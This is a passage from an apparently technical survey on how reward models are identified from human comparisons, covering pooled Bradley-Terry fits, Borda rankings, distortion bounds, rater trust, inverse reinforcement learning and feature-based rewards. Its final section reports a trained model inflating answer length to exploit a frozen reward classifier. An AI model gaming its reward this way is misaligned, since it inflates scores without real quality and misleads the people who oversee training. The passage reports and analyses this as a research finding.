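In the fitted model, A's reward is therefore higher than B's by $\log(0.617/0.383)$, or about 0.48. But when we average the raters' own values, or *utilities*, B's average is 0.4 higher than A's, because $0.7\times2-0.3\times6=-0.4$.

The smaller group's strong preference has little effect because nobody can choose B more than 100 percent of the time. If this group favored B by 60 instead of 6, the average would put B ahead by 16.6, but the fitted model would still put A ahead by about 0.48. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the general pattern for linear reward models when the differences between answers are normally distributed. The pooled fit is then proportional to a weighted average of the raters' preferences. The weights are smaller for raters whose choices are more predictable, so people who care more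 or choose more carefully have less influence relative to the strength of their preferences.

Collecting more choices of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because a population in which everyone favors A by 0.48 would produce the same 61.7 percent. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that, under any continuous choice model, anonymous comparisons are not enough to determine which answer has the higher average utility, even when there are only two types of rater.

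### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, or a passing mood. In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. These users slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which barely helps the majority and may leave poorer students unable to afford college.

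They also worked out what the fitted model computes in such cases. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of all choices that favor answer $a$ over answer $b$, and suppose that raters compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, the slope of the loss is zero for every answer, which means that

$$\sum_b\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_b p(a,b).$$

The left side increases with $r(a)$, so answers with higher rewards have higher totals on the right. Dividing that total by the number of answers gives the *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins. Bradley-Terry training therefore ranks answers as the Borda voting rule would. If all raters have the same reward, this ranking matches the order of their utilities, but it may not if their rewards differ.

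Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups who rate summaries. One group values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0, another at 0, 1 and 4, and the third at 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, 1 compared with 1.33 for both long and short ones. But they win 50.3 percent of comparisons against either long or short summaries, so the reward model ranks them first.

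The Borda count also depends on how often raters see each answer. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and a second group of equal size values them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. DPO ranks it first if the third answer makes up 2 percent of the sampled answers, but not if it makes up 4 percent. This happens even with unlimited data and every pair compared. Using rewards estimated from Pew Research Center surveys, Shirali and colleagues found that changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top choice for 136.

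### Training on two sets of instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the HH-RLHF dataset to test the effect of hidden context. Raters chose the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

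They also trained models that give each answer a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the other, called categorical, outputs probabilities for a fixed list of reward values. In the rows marked "cautious", the score is the 1st percentile of the distribution, so an answer scores well only if it does well under nearly every hidden context.

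| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

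The ordinary model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the prompts. Cautious scoring helped, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness, but predicting a distribution did not help by itself. The distributions also showed that the model's inputs were missing information. In the mean-and-variance models, the answers accounted for 89 percent of the variation in reward with training data on helpfulness alone, 77 percent with data on harmlessness alone, and 53 percent with data on both.

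Here the disagreement came from the instructions, and everyone would agree to avoid a harmful answer. When people disagree because their interests differ, someone has to decide whose low score should count.

### Comparing strengths of preference between people

The calculation that put B ahead by 0.4 assumed that a unit of reward means the same for every rater. But each rater's unit depends on that rater's own noise, so the 30 percent may choose B so reliably either because they care three times as much as the others or because their choices are a third as noisy. If they are only less noisy, they favor B by 2 in the majority's units, and A is ahead on average by $0.7\times2-0.3\times2=0.8$. Even unlimited choices from every rater, each labeled with the rater's name, would fit both explanations.

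So even the claim that the pooled reward gets this example wrong depends on an assumption about how to compare people. Aouad and colleagues justify averaging with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society all rank gambles by expected utility, and society never goes against a unanimous preference, then social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, and rescaling one person's utility has the same effect as changing that person's weight.

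Other ways of combining rewards need even more information. Suppose a developer wants the answer that is best for the worse-off group. Say A is worth 2 to the majority and 0 to the minority, while B is worth 0 and 6. The answers tie, because the worse-off group gets 0 from each. Adding 10 to both of the majority's values would fit their choices equally well, but B would then win, because the worse-off group would get 6 from B and 0 from A. Adding 10 to both of the minority's values instead would make A win. These constants don't change how a sum ranks the answers, because they raise both totals equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums rank the answers in the same order for every set of rewards that fits people's choices. They use equal weights but consider the choice of weights a social and political question, since a policymaker might want to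 give disadvantaged people more weight.

### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, make strengths of preference comparable by assuming that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every rater chooses A over B with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(A)-u(B)))$, where the sharpness $\kappa$ is the same for everyone. (They write $\kappa$ as beta, but it is not the weight on the KL penalty.) The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, given unlimited comparisons and the population that makes this ratio largest.

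If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D=\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}.$$

When raters choose the best possible answer over the worst 99 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is about 4.6 and $D$ is 2.34. A population comes close to this limit if 4.5 percent of raters value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining raters value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. Raters then split evenly on every pair of answers, so their choices don't reveal which answer is special. Its average utility is 0.045, compared with 0.019 for the others. If there are many answers, any method will probably miss it.

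*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves a distortion of $D$, the best possible guarantee. It replaces the reward with a game between policies and looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons. Without a KL limit, it matches a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

RLHF has worse guarantees, and in this analysis DPO has the same ones as RLHF. Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most $D^2$, which is 5.5 in the example, and for large $\kappa$ it is at least about $\kappa$. With a KL limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$, and it has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. The exponential case depends on raters mostly seeing an answer that the reference model rarely gives. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from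 the reference model, as they often do.

Nash learning would choose A in the example with two groups, because A wins 62 percent of the comparisons. If A is worth 1/3 to the majority and 0 to the minority, and B is worth 0 to the majority and 1 to the minority, B's average utility is 1.29 times A's. This ratio depends on where zero utility is set. If the majority valued both answers 0.6 higher, the choices would be the same but the ratio would be 1.10.

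### The case for one pooled reward

Worst cases may be rare, and a single reward may often be good enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, pooled training ranks answers by average utility if the raters' deviations from that average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each answer.

Aouad and colleagues instead assume symmetry, meaning that deviations above the average are as common as equally large deviations below it. The majority then prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. The usual loss can still rank answers in the wrong order, so they replace it with one that counts only how many choices the reward predicts correctly. In simulations with personas modeled on real people, the usual reward model disagreed with the average preference on 12 percent of pairs, while their model disagreed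 on 8 percent. Shirali and colleagues simulated three groups with different tastes in length and found that an ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the average in 89.6 percent of test cases.

A developer may also want a shared reward. Shirali and colleagues note that a common standard of truth or safety can matter more than individual taste, and that a developer may not know what type of user is asking. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving extreme preferences less weight can be an advantage, since catering to the people who hold them could be dangerous.

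These are good arguments for questions on which most people want roughly the same thing. But an agreement rate near 90 percent is less reassuring if the errors fall on prompts where a minority has a lot at stake, like the one about college aid. Symmetry fails in such cases. In the two-group example, 70 percent of raters are 2.4 units above the average difference and 30 percent are 5.6 units below it. Nobody could detect this asymmetry from the anonymous choices between A and B, because a symmetric population could produce the same 61.7 percent.

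### Careless raters and raters who answer in reverse

Some disagreement comes from mistakes or sabotage, not from different values. If a developer knows which rater made each choice, it may be possible to estimate how reliable each one is. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, assume that all raters respond to the same reward but give each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$:

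$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B\text{ by rater }k)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k(r(A)-r(B))\big).$$

A careful rater has a high trust value, one who picks at random has a value of zero, and one who systematically answers in reverse has a negative value. The reversed rater's answers are as informative as the careful rater's once the developer knows to flip them.

Hosseini and colleagues prove that unlimited data determine the reward and the trust values up to a constant and a common scale, which may be negative. This requires that comparisons by raters with nonzero trust link all the options, and that those raters are linked to each other by pairs they have both compared, where the two options have unequal rewards. Setting the largest absolute trust value to 1 fixes the size of the scale but not its sign, because reversing the signs of the reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged.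 Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward likewise produced the same behavior as the originals. The data can therefore show that two raters' trust values have the opposite sign from a third's, but not which of them are positive.

The training method of Hosseini and colleagues settles the sign by majority. It starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every rater, so the larger group sets the initial direction. The method found the correct sign in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one reversed, but in none of the runs with one reliable rater and three reversed.

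The method depends heavily on the assumption that all raters share one reward. The model fits the two groups above perfectly if A's reward is 6 higher than B's, the majority has a trust value of 1/3, and the minority has a trust value of $-1$. The method would then treat the minority's votes for B as evidence for A. From this pair alone, a developer can't tell a rater with different values from one who answers in reverse. If the two groups agreed on most other prompts, a single trust value per rater would no longer fit, and the developer could notice the problem.

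*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It estimates how often each rater reports each label for a given true preference, uses those rates to update its estimate of the true preferences, and repeats. The method also assumes that every pair has one true preference, so it counts sincere disagreement as error.

### What the remedies need to know about raters

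Predicting a distribution of rewards requires no information about who is judging, but comparisons alone do not determine the distribution. In a model with normally distributed rewards, doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that the mean and standard deviation can be determined by adding two judgments of each answer, on whether it exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. For example, if 84 percent of judges say an answer exceeds a threshold of 0 and 50 percent say it exceeds a threshold of 1, its mean and standard deviation are both about 1. In their experiments, the judgments came from other reward models and language models, so the quality of the results depends on how well those models judge.

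Even just knowing that two choices came from the same person helps reveal disagreement. In the example with two groups, suppose that each rater compares A and B twice and chooses independently each time. If everyone favored A by 0.48, 38 percent would choose A both times. With the two groups, 54 percent would. Shirali and colleagues use such linked choices to estimate how much raters disagree and to correct DPO for it. The raters can stay anonymous, but the correction is only approximate.

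DPO can recover the average exactly if every type of rater labels every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B depend only on the sum of the raters' utility differences. For a panel of seven raters from the larger group and three from the smaller, that sum is $7\times2-3\times6=-4$, and dividing by ten gives the average of $-0.4$. But such a panel would be unanimous only about once in three million votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every loss of this kind that recovers the best policy has to discard the split votes. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids discarding them, but the developer must know each rater's type and train several models.

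A developer who also knows the user's group can give different groups different answers. Serving A to the 70 percent and B to the 30 percent gives everyone their favorite, without any need to compare how strongly different people feel. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the bound $D$ to every group on a list chosen in advance, even when the groups overlap. The method needs only one comparison per rater, but it also needs each person's group memberships, both in training and in use. If the members of a group share a favorite answer that the KL limit allows, the guaranteed distortion for that group approaches 1.

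Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on a survey in which 3,369 people had rated four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served of six groups, distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with one policy for everyone. Picking a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the single Nash policy left some group worse off than random choice did. On six explanations of why the sky is blue, rated by a language model playing different people, the figures were 1.07 for the group method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for random choice. They used the ratings themselves as utilities, which assumes that a given rating represents the same utility for everyone.

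## Collecting data that rules out more rewards

Someone who exercises on 80 percent of days may enjoy exercise, or may dislike it and put up with it to be fit. A longer record of the same person can't separate these explanations, but the habits of a less patient person with the same values can. With a noise level of 1, the log odds of exercising are $\gamma b-c$, where $b$ is the daily benefit of being fit and $c$ the cost of a session. Suppose the first person's discount factor is 0.9. The second person's is 0.5, and they exercise on only about 7 percent of days. Then

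$$0.9\,b-c=1.39,\qquad 0.5\,b-c=-2.61.$$

Subtracting gives $b=10$, so $c=7.61$. Both people therefore dislike exercise and value fitness. If the second person had also exercised on 80 percent of days, $b$ would be 0, and both would enjoy exercise and place no value on fitness.

### Two discount factors or two sets of dynamics

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 2. Take two entropy-regularized agents with the same reward and the same known $\lambda$, but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Theorem 1 expresses the reward through either agent's policy and value function, and the two expressions must agree:

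$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi_1(a\mid s)}{\pi_2(a\mid s)}=\Big[v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s'\mid s,a)v_2(s')\Big]-\Big[v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)v_1(s')\Big].$$

The observer knows the left side. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. They determine the reward up to a constant if the pair of environments is *value-distinguishing*. This means that whenever two functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfy

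$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)w_1(s')=w_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s'\mid s,a)w_2(s')$$

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. Each side is a change to the reward that one of the agents would not notice, so the condition says that no change escapes both agents except adding a constant. In the exercise example, the patient person doesn't notice changes that keep $0.9b-c$ fixed, and the impatient one doesn't notice changes that keep $0.5b-c$ fixed. Any real change in $b$ or $c$ alters at least one of the two.

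Different dynamics can also provide a second equation. If exercise made the second person fit only half the time, their log odds at a discount factor of 0.9 would be $0.45b-c$.

The condition is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a test of whether a single matrix, built from the discount factors and transition probabilities, has rank $2n-1$. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. Cao and colleagues show that two different discount rates are enough for a version of Kalman's problem with one state variable, random noise and a quadratic reward.

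They also ran a simulation with a known true reward, 10 states and five actions, and started the search from six random points. Fitting one agent's policy reproduced the behavior but not the reward. Adding a second agent, with a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

However, a unique solution can still be hard to estimate. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations are poorly conditioned, small errors in the observed policies cause large errors in the reward. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, for example, the two people would satisfy the theorem, but their log odds would differ by only $0.01b$. Mistaking 80 percent for 79 would then shift the estimate of $b$ by about 6, compared with 0.15 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5.

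### Environments chosen by an experimenter

The theorem relies on noisy agents. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) instead studies agents that act optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state. The experimenter can design the environments in which these agents act.

Their method first finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the candidate states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state it likes at least as much as the other. One environment can include all the pairs, so each round halves the number of candidates. In every remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent shows where that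 state's reward lies between the two extremes. With 100 states, this takes about seven rounds to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven more to locate all the other rewards to within 1 percent of the range.

Amin and Singh recover the reward only up to scale and shift. Cao and colleagues also determine the scale, leaving only the shift unknown, because they can measure the reward relative to the agent's known noise level, which isn't possible with a perfect agent.

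Few experimenters can rearrange the world this freely, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a maze of 100 cells. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the others had none. Even in the best result from a single maze, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged more than 5. They therefore chose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible in the worst case. They prove that this strategy eliminates nearly as many candidates as the best possible strategy, using only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

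Varied tasks are needed even when the person can help the machine learn the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that a method in which a person and a machine act together, and the person can actively reduce the machine's uncertainty, still leaves the reward unidentified if there is only one task.

### When a deadline is enough

A deadline can replace the second agent, because on the last day a person acts like someone with a discount factor of zero. Exercise then brings no future benefit, so the log odds of exercising are just $-c$. Someone with $c=7.61$ would exercise on about one last day in 2,000, while someone who enjoyed exercise would still exercise on 80 percent of them. However, the observer must see many last days and know what being fit is worth afterwards.

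In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out when this succeeds if each action in a given state has only one possible outcome. With a single starting state, the behavior of an entropy-regularized agent always determines the total reward of each trajectory up to a constant, which they call *weak identifiability*. *Strong identifiability* means determining the reward of every action in every state up to one constant. To test for it when there is no discounting, they build a matrix of how often each possible trajectory passes through each state and action. If the matrix has full rank, the totals determine the individual rewards.

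Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes. They prove that the agent must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, which is impossible for text because a text of five tokens exists only after five tokens. The end of an answer therefore doesn't determine how to divide credit among its tokens. Only weak identifiability remains, which for answers to one prompt leaves the same constant undetermined as comparisons do.

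### Why varied conditions do not fix prompt constants

Rolland and colleagues found a limit that matters for chatbots. If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, researchers can't identify the reward, no matter how many agents they observe. For example, suppose someone enjoys sunny days more than rainy ones, by the same amount whether they exercise or rest. They can't affect the weather, so this preference never influences what they do, and it wouldn't in a sunnier place either.

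Failing to identify the reward is often harmless. In a simulated grid of 400 states with a random wind, demonstrations from four demonstrators who faced different winds were enough to train the best policy for any other wind, although they did not identify the reward.

If a chatbot's answer has no effect on what the next user asks, a developer can't learn the prompt constants by watching people choose answers to the same prompts mixed in different proportions. To find them, the developer has to ask raters for judgments that go beyond a single prompt.

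### Comparing answers to different prompts

In the earlier example, answer A to the first prompt had a reward of 3 and answer D to the second had a reward of 1, each plus an unknown constant for its prompt. Comparing A with D would reveal how far apart the constants are. If both constants are zero, 88 percent of raters should prefer A to D. If the first is zero and the second is 10, almost none should.

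Each comparison of this kind gives one equation for the difference between two prompt constants. With $n$ prompts, there are $n-1$ differences to find, because a constant shared by all the prompts cancels. Finding them takes at least $n-1$ linking pairs, and $n-1$ are enough if they connect all the prompts. This count holds if enough raters judge each pair to estimate how often they prefer each answer, and if comparisons within each prompt have already determined the reward differences between its answers.

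The arrangement of the links matters as well as their number. If 100 raters split about evenly on each pair, each estimated difference has a standard error of 0.2. Linking 1,000 prompts in a chain takes 999 pairs and gives a standard error of about 6.3 between the two ends. Linking every other prompt to one central prompt takes the same number of pairs, but no two prompts are more than two links apart, so the standard error is at most 0.28. Either design requires almost 100,000 judgments, although a reward model that generalizes between similar prompts should need fewer. The judgments are worth collecting for filtering answers or comparing average scores, but not for training with a KL penalty, which doesn't depend on the constants.

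*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* found no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt. In its simulations, a gold reward model supplied the labels, and comparisons between prompts led to better reward models than comparisons within prompts. But a gold model always scores answers on a common scale, so these simulations can't show whether people do. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) states explicitly that comparisons between prompts are possible if people judge by a single reward that covers all prompts. It also cautions that the reward may change so abruptly from prompt to prompt that what a model learns on one doesn't transfer to another.

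Raters might also answer a different question from the one the developer intends. A rater asked to choose between a birthday poem and advice about a drug may choose the topic they find more important. Asking which response better serves the user who asked for it would be closer to what the developer needs, but that is harder to judge.

### Judging answers against fixed thresholds

Judging answers against a fixed standard can make rewards comparable across prompts without anyone having to compare a poem with a drug dose. If the noise is known, one threshold is enough to determine a prompt's constant, because the share of judges who consider an answer acceptable shows how far its reward is from the threshold.

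When the spread of judgments also varies from answer to answer, a developer needs the two thresholds of Fang and colleagues, which determine an answer's mean reward $r$ and standard deviation $s$. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the low and high thresholds, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the standard normal scores for the shares of judges who place the answer above each. Then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

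Suppose a reward of 0 means acceptable and 1 means good. If 16 percent of judges call a drug answer acceptable and 2.3 percent call it good, $z_1$ is $-1$ and $z_2$ is $-2$, so $s$ is 1 and $r$ is $-1$. A developer filtering training data wants to know that this answer is below the acceptable level, even if it beats every other answer to its prompt.

This method requires two extra labels per answer and assumes that judges apply the same standard to every answer. If they grade medical answers more strictly than poems, the learned constants will include that difference in strictness.

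In Fang and colleagues' simulations, their method recovered the true means and variances, while methods that used only comparisons did not. It also improved reward models and the chatbots trained on them across four real datasets. But the threshold labels in those datasets came from models, not people, and the thresholds were set at fixed percentiles of the models' scores. An answer above a threshold had therefore scored better than a certain share of the other answers, but all of the answers could still have been bad. The experiments support the statistical method more than the idea that people can apply a fixed standard.

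### Strength from response times and agreement

The time a rater takes to choose may show how strong the preference is, because people tend to decide faster when they have a clear favorite. The *ResponseRank* method of Kaufmann and colleagues uses only the order of response times within groups, such as all the choices of one rater, so that a slow reader is not mistaken for someone with weak preferences.

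Suppose a rater chooses apples over oranges in 1.2 seconds and bananas over grapes in 2.3 seconds. If the reward differences are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the method gives this result the probability

$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator stands for a reward difference of zero and pushes both differences to be positive. Differences of 1.7 and 0.5 give a probability of 0.42, but swapping them gives 0.17, so training favors a larger difference for the faster choice. If the group has only one choice, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

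This makes it possible to compare reward differences even when each pair has only one label, although it doesn't determine the unit of reward. Response times are easy to record, but the developer needs to know which choices belong together, and a rater may take longer simply because an answer is long.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with known rewards, simulated response times and a different speed for each group. It matched Bradley-Terry's accuracy with 61 to 83 percent of the data. Shuffling the response times removed the advantage, so the gain came from the information in them. In their language-model experiments, they used agreement between raters instead of response times. These results show that a good signal of preference strength is useful, but they are only indirect evidence that response times provide one when people read chatbot answers.

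### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating answers is much cheaper than paying people to judge them. Han and colleagues therefore propose generating many answers to each prompt and labeling only the most informative pairs.

A labeled pair is more informative when the choice is uncertain and when the pair differs from those already labeled. Under Bradley-Terry, a label on a pair with choice probabilities of 73% and 27% gives more than four times as much information about the reward difference as a label on a pair with probabilities of 95% and 5%. If every labeled pair differs mainly in length, another such pair adds little, but a pair that differs in tone may reveal how much the reward depends on tone. Han and colleagues combine both factors in an *information matrix*, which measures how well a set of pairs determines the parameters that matter for the final model. They prove upper and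 lower bounds showing that this matrix governs how far a DPO-trained model falls short of the best one.

Their designs made better use of labels than common alternatives in simulations and in experiments on film reviews and chatbot conversations. Since every pair compares answers to the same prompt, no design can determine the prompt constants.

### Combining sources with different gaps

In the framework of Skalse and colleagues, unlimited data from one source narrows the reward to an equivalence class, and a reward fits two sources only if it lies in both classes. A second source therefore rules out more rewards only if it distinguishes between some that the first leaves in the same class. The two exercisers are useful together because each leaves a different line of possible values for $b$ and $c$, and the lines cross at one point. Adding a noiseless ranking to unlimited noisy comparisons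 of the same answers would rule out nothing more, because the comparisons already determine the ranking. One threshold judgment per prompt would supply the constant that the comparisons leave undetermined.

When data is limited, even a redundant source can reduce errors. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) combines comparisons with demonstrations by treating good demonstrations as preferable to the learner's current behavior and bad ones as worse. In tests with feedback generated from a known reward, this method outperformed the usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and then from comparisons. Brown, Ek and Mullins also found that mixing types of feedback often worked better than using only one.

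Chatbot developers already have demonstrations, since people write good answers for the first step of RLHF. These demonstrations can link the model's own answers to better ones it would rarely produce. But the method needs a noise level for each type of feedback, and a wrong level would give that feedback too much or too little weight.

Asking raters for more information can also introduce new unknowns. Drago and colleagues let raters call two answers incomparable, so they had to replace the single reward with several. This leaves more than a constant shift undetermined.

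### A unique reward can still be wrong

The observer could infer the two exercisers' values only because the observer knew how patient they were. If the observer thought the second person's discount factor was 0.7 instead of 0.5, the equations would give $b=20$ and $c=16.61$. This reward is unique and fits both people perfectly, but it puts the value of fitness at twice its true value. Using it, the observer would also predict that a third person with the same values as the first two and a discount factor of 0.8 exercises on 35 percent of days, when the true figure is 60 percent.

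*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found the same problem in simulation. In a toy environment with two demonstrators, every pair of discount factors tested gave exactly one reward up to a constant, and about 40 percent of these rewards transferred poorly to new tasks. With the full set of demonstrators, only the true discount factors fit. More varied data can therefore expose some wrong assumptions, but not all, because a person who wants the opposite of what the observer infers and always chooses badly would still act as the observer expects in every new environment.

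Even with the correct choice model, a person's behavior may not identify their reward. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) constructs two rewards that produce the same behavior in someone who discounts non-exponentially but have different best policies under exponential discounting. Observing the person who always plans to start tomorrow may therefore not reveal what a consistent version of that person should do.

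Data from raters have the same weakness. The rater who cares only about truth but believes that confident answers are usually right may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one from another prompt, place it above both thresholds, choose it quickly, and agree with everyone who shares the belief. All these data would make a developer more certain that people want confident answers.

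## How modeling choices select one reward, and how to test the selection

When many rewards fit the data, the one that training returns depends on a convention, a search rule, a prior belief, the features the reward may use, or the network that training started from. Some of these choices only select one of several equivalent rewards, much as choosing between meters and feet doesn't change a length, but others determine what the reward implies about unobserved cases.

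### Conventions, margins and priors

Fixing the control weight at 1 in Kalman's problem only chooses a unit, because every cost has an equivalent with a control weight of 1 that leads to the same control law in any environment. Setting the off-diagonal weights to zero, as the 1965 study of human operators also did, can change the control law in a new environment. For the cart, it picks one of many costs that give the same control law on the track but different ones on the moving surface, so it is a claim about what the controller is meant to achieve.

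Ng and Russell's margin also assumes more than a label shows. Suppose an agent can go to any of three places, A, B or C, and always goes to A. With rewards between −1 and 1, their linear program gives A a reward of 1 and both B and C a reward of −1. This reward implies that if A closes, the agent will be indifferent between B and C, although nothing in its behavior supports that. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar case to warn against testing a reward only by training an agent on it. A reward can rank A first, as the user does, but rank B and C in the wrong order. An agent trained on it will still go to A, so the error won't affect its behavior until A is unavailable.

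Bayesian IRL makes the selection explicit by starting from a prior, which assigns each reward a probability before any data are observed. Data change the relative odds of two rewards only when the rewards predict different behavior, so the odds within an equivalence class stay at their prior values.

For the person who exercises on 80 percent of days, unlimited data show only that $0.9b-c=1.39$. Suppose the prior treats the benefit of fitness $b$ and the cost of a session $c$ as independent and normally distributed around zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable values are then $b=0.69$ and $c=-0.77$, so the person seems to enjoy exercise and value fitness about equally. If the prior standard deviation of $b$ is 10 instead, the most probable values are $b=1.52$ and $c=-0.02$, and the person seems to exercise almost entirely to be fit. If an illness then leaves them unfit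 whether or not they exercise, the first reward predicts exercise on 68 percent of days and the second on 50 percent.

The full posterior shows uncertainty that its peak leaves out. Under the first prior, the standard deviation of $c$ stays at 0.67 however long the record gets, so the data haven't determined $c$.

### A reward made of eight named features

Restricting a reward to a few features rules out far more candidates. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, July 2026) introduced a method of this kind, PARED, which learns a reward from demonstrations without any comparisons. Eight numbers describe each answer: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from a prompted language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the answers of the model in training, using the eight numbers,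 their squares and their pairwise products, for a total of 44 weights and a constant. The reward is $\log D$, where $D$ is the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration.

Two answers with the same eight feature values get the same reward, even if they differ in other ways. The choice of features therefore affects how the reward function scores new answers, and no number of demonstrations can make up for a missing feature.

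GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, although the paper's title suggests that people did. Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 of them, half written for adults and half for children, to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with the original Qwen model's. The table gives the share of comparisons that each trained model won, excluding ties.

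| Training method | Starting from the original model | Starting after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximizing the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did best as a second step after imitation, though its margin over DPO is within the statistical uncertainty. Maximizing the two scores directly made the imitation-trained model worse, so learning the feature weights from demonstrations helped here, but not for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. In that model, direct maximization after imitation won 75.9 percent of comparisons, while PARED won 61.8 percent.

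The length feature shows how such a reward can fail. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and then froze it, it had positive weights on length. During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. For an adult's answer, that much growth multiplies the odds of being classified as a demonstration by about 11 through the length weights alone, before counting interactions with other features. By the end, the classifier scored a random demonstration above a random answer from the trained model only 7.6 percent of the time, and the model's win rate was 58.1 percent.

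Refitting the classifier on recent answers during training kept answers near 648 tokens long and gave the 85.8 percent in the table. Removing length from the features worked nearly as well, giving 83.7 percent with a frozen classifier. Including length, one of eight features, had lowered the frozen reward's result by 26 percentage points. The problem was easy to trace to length because the features had names.

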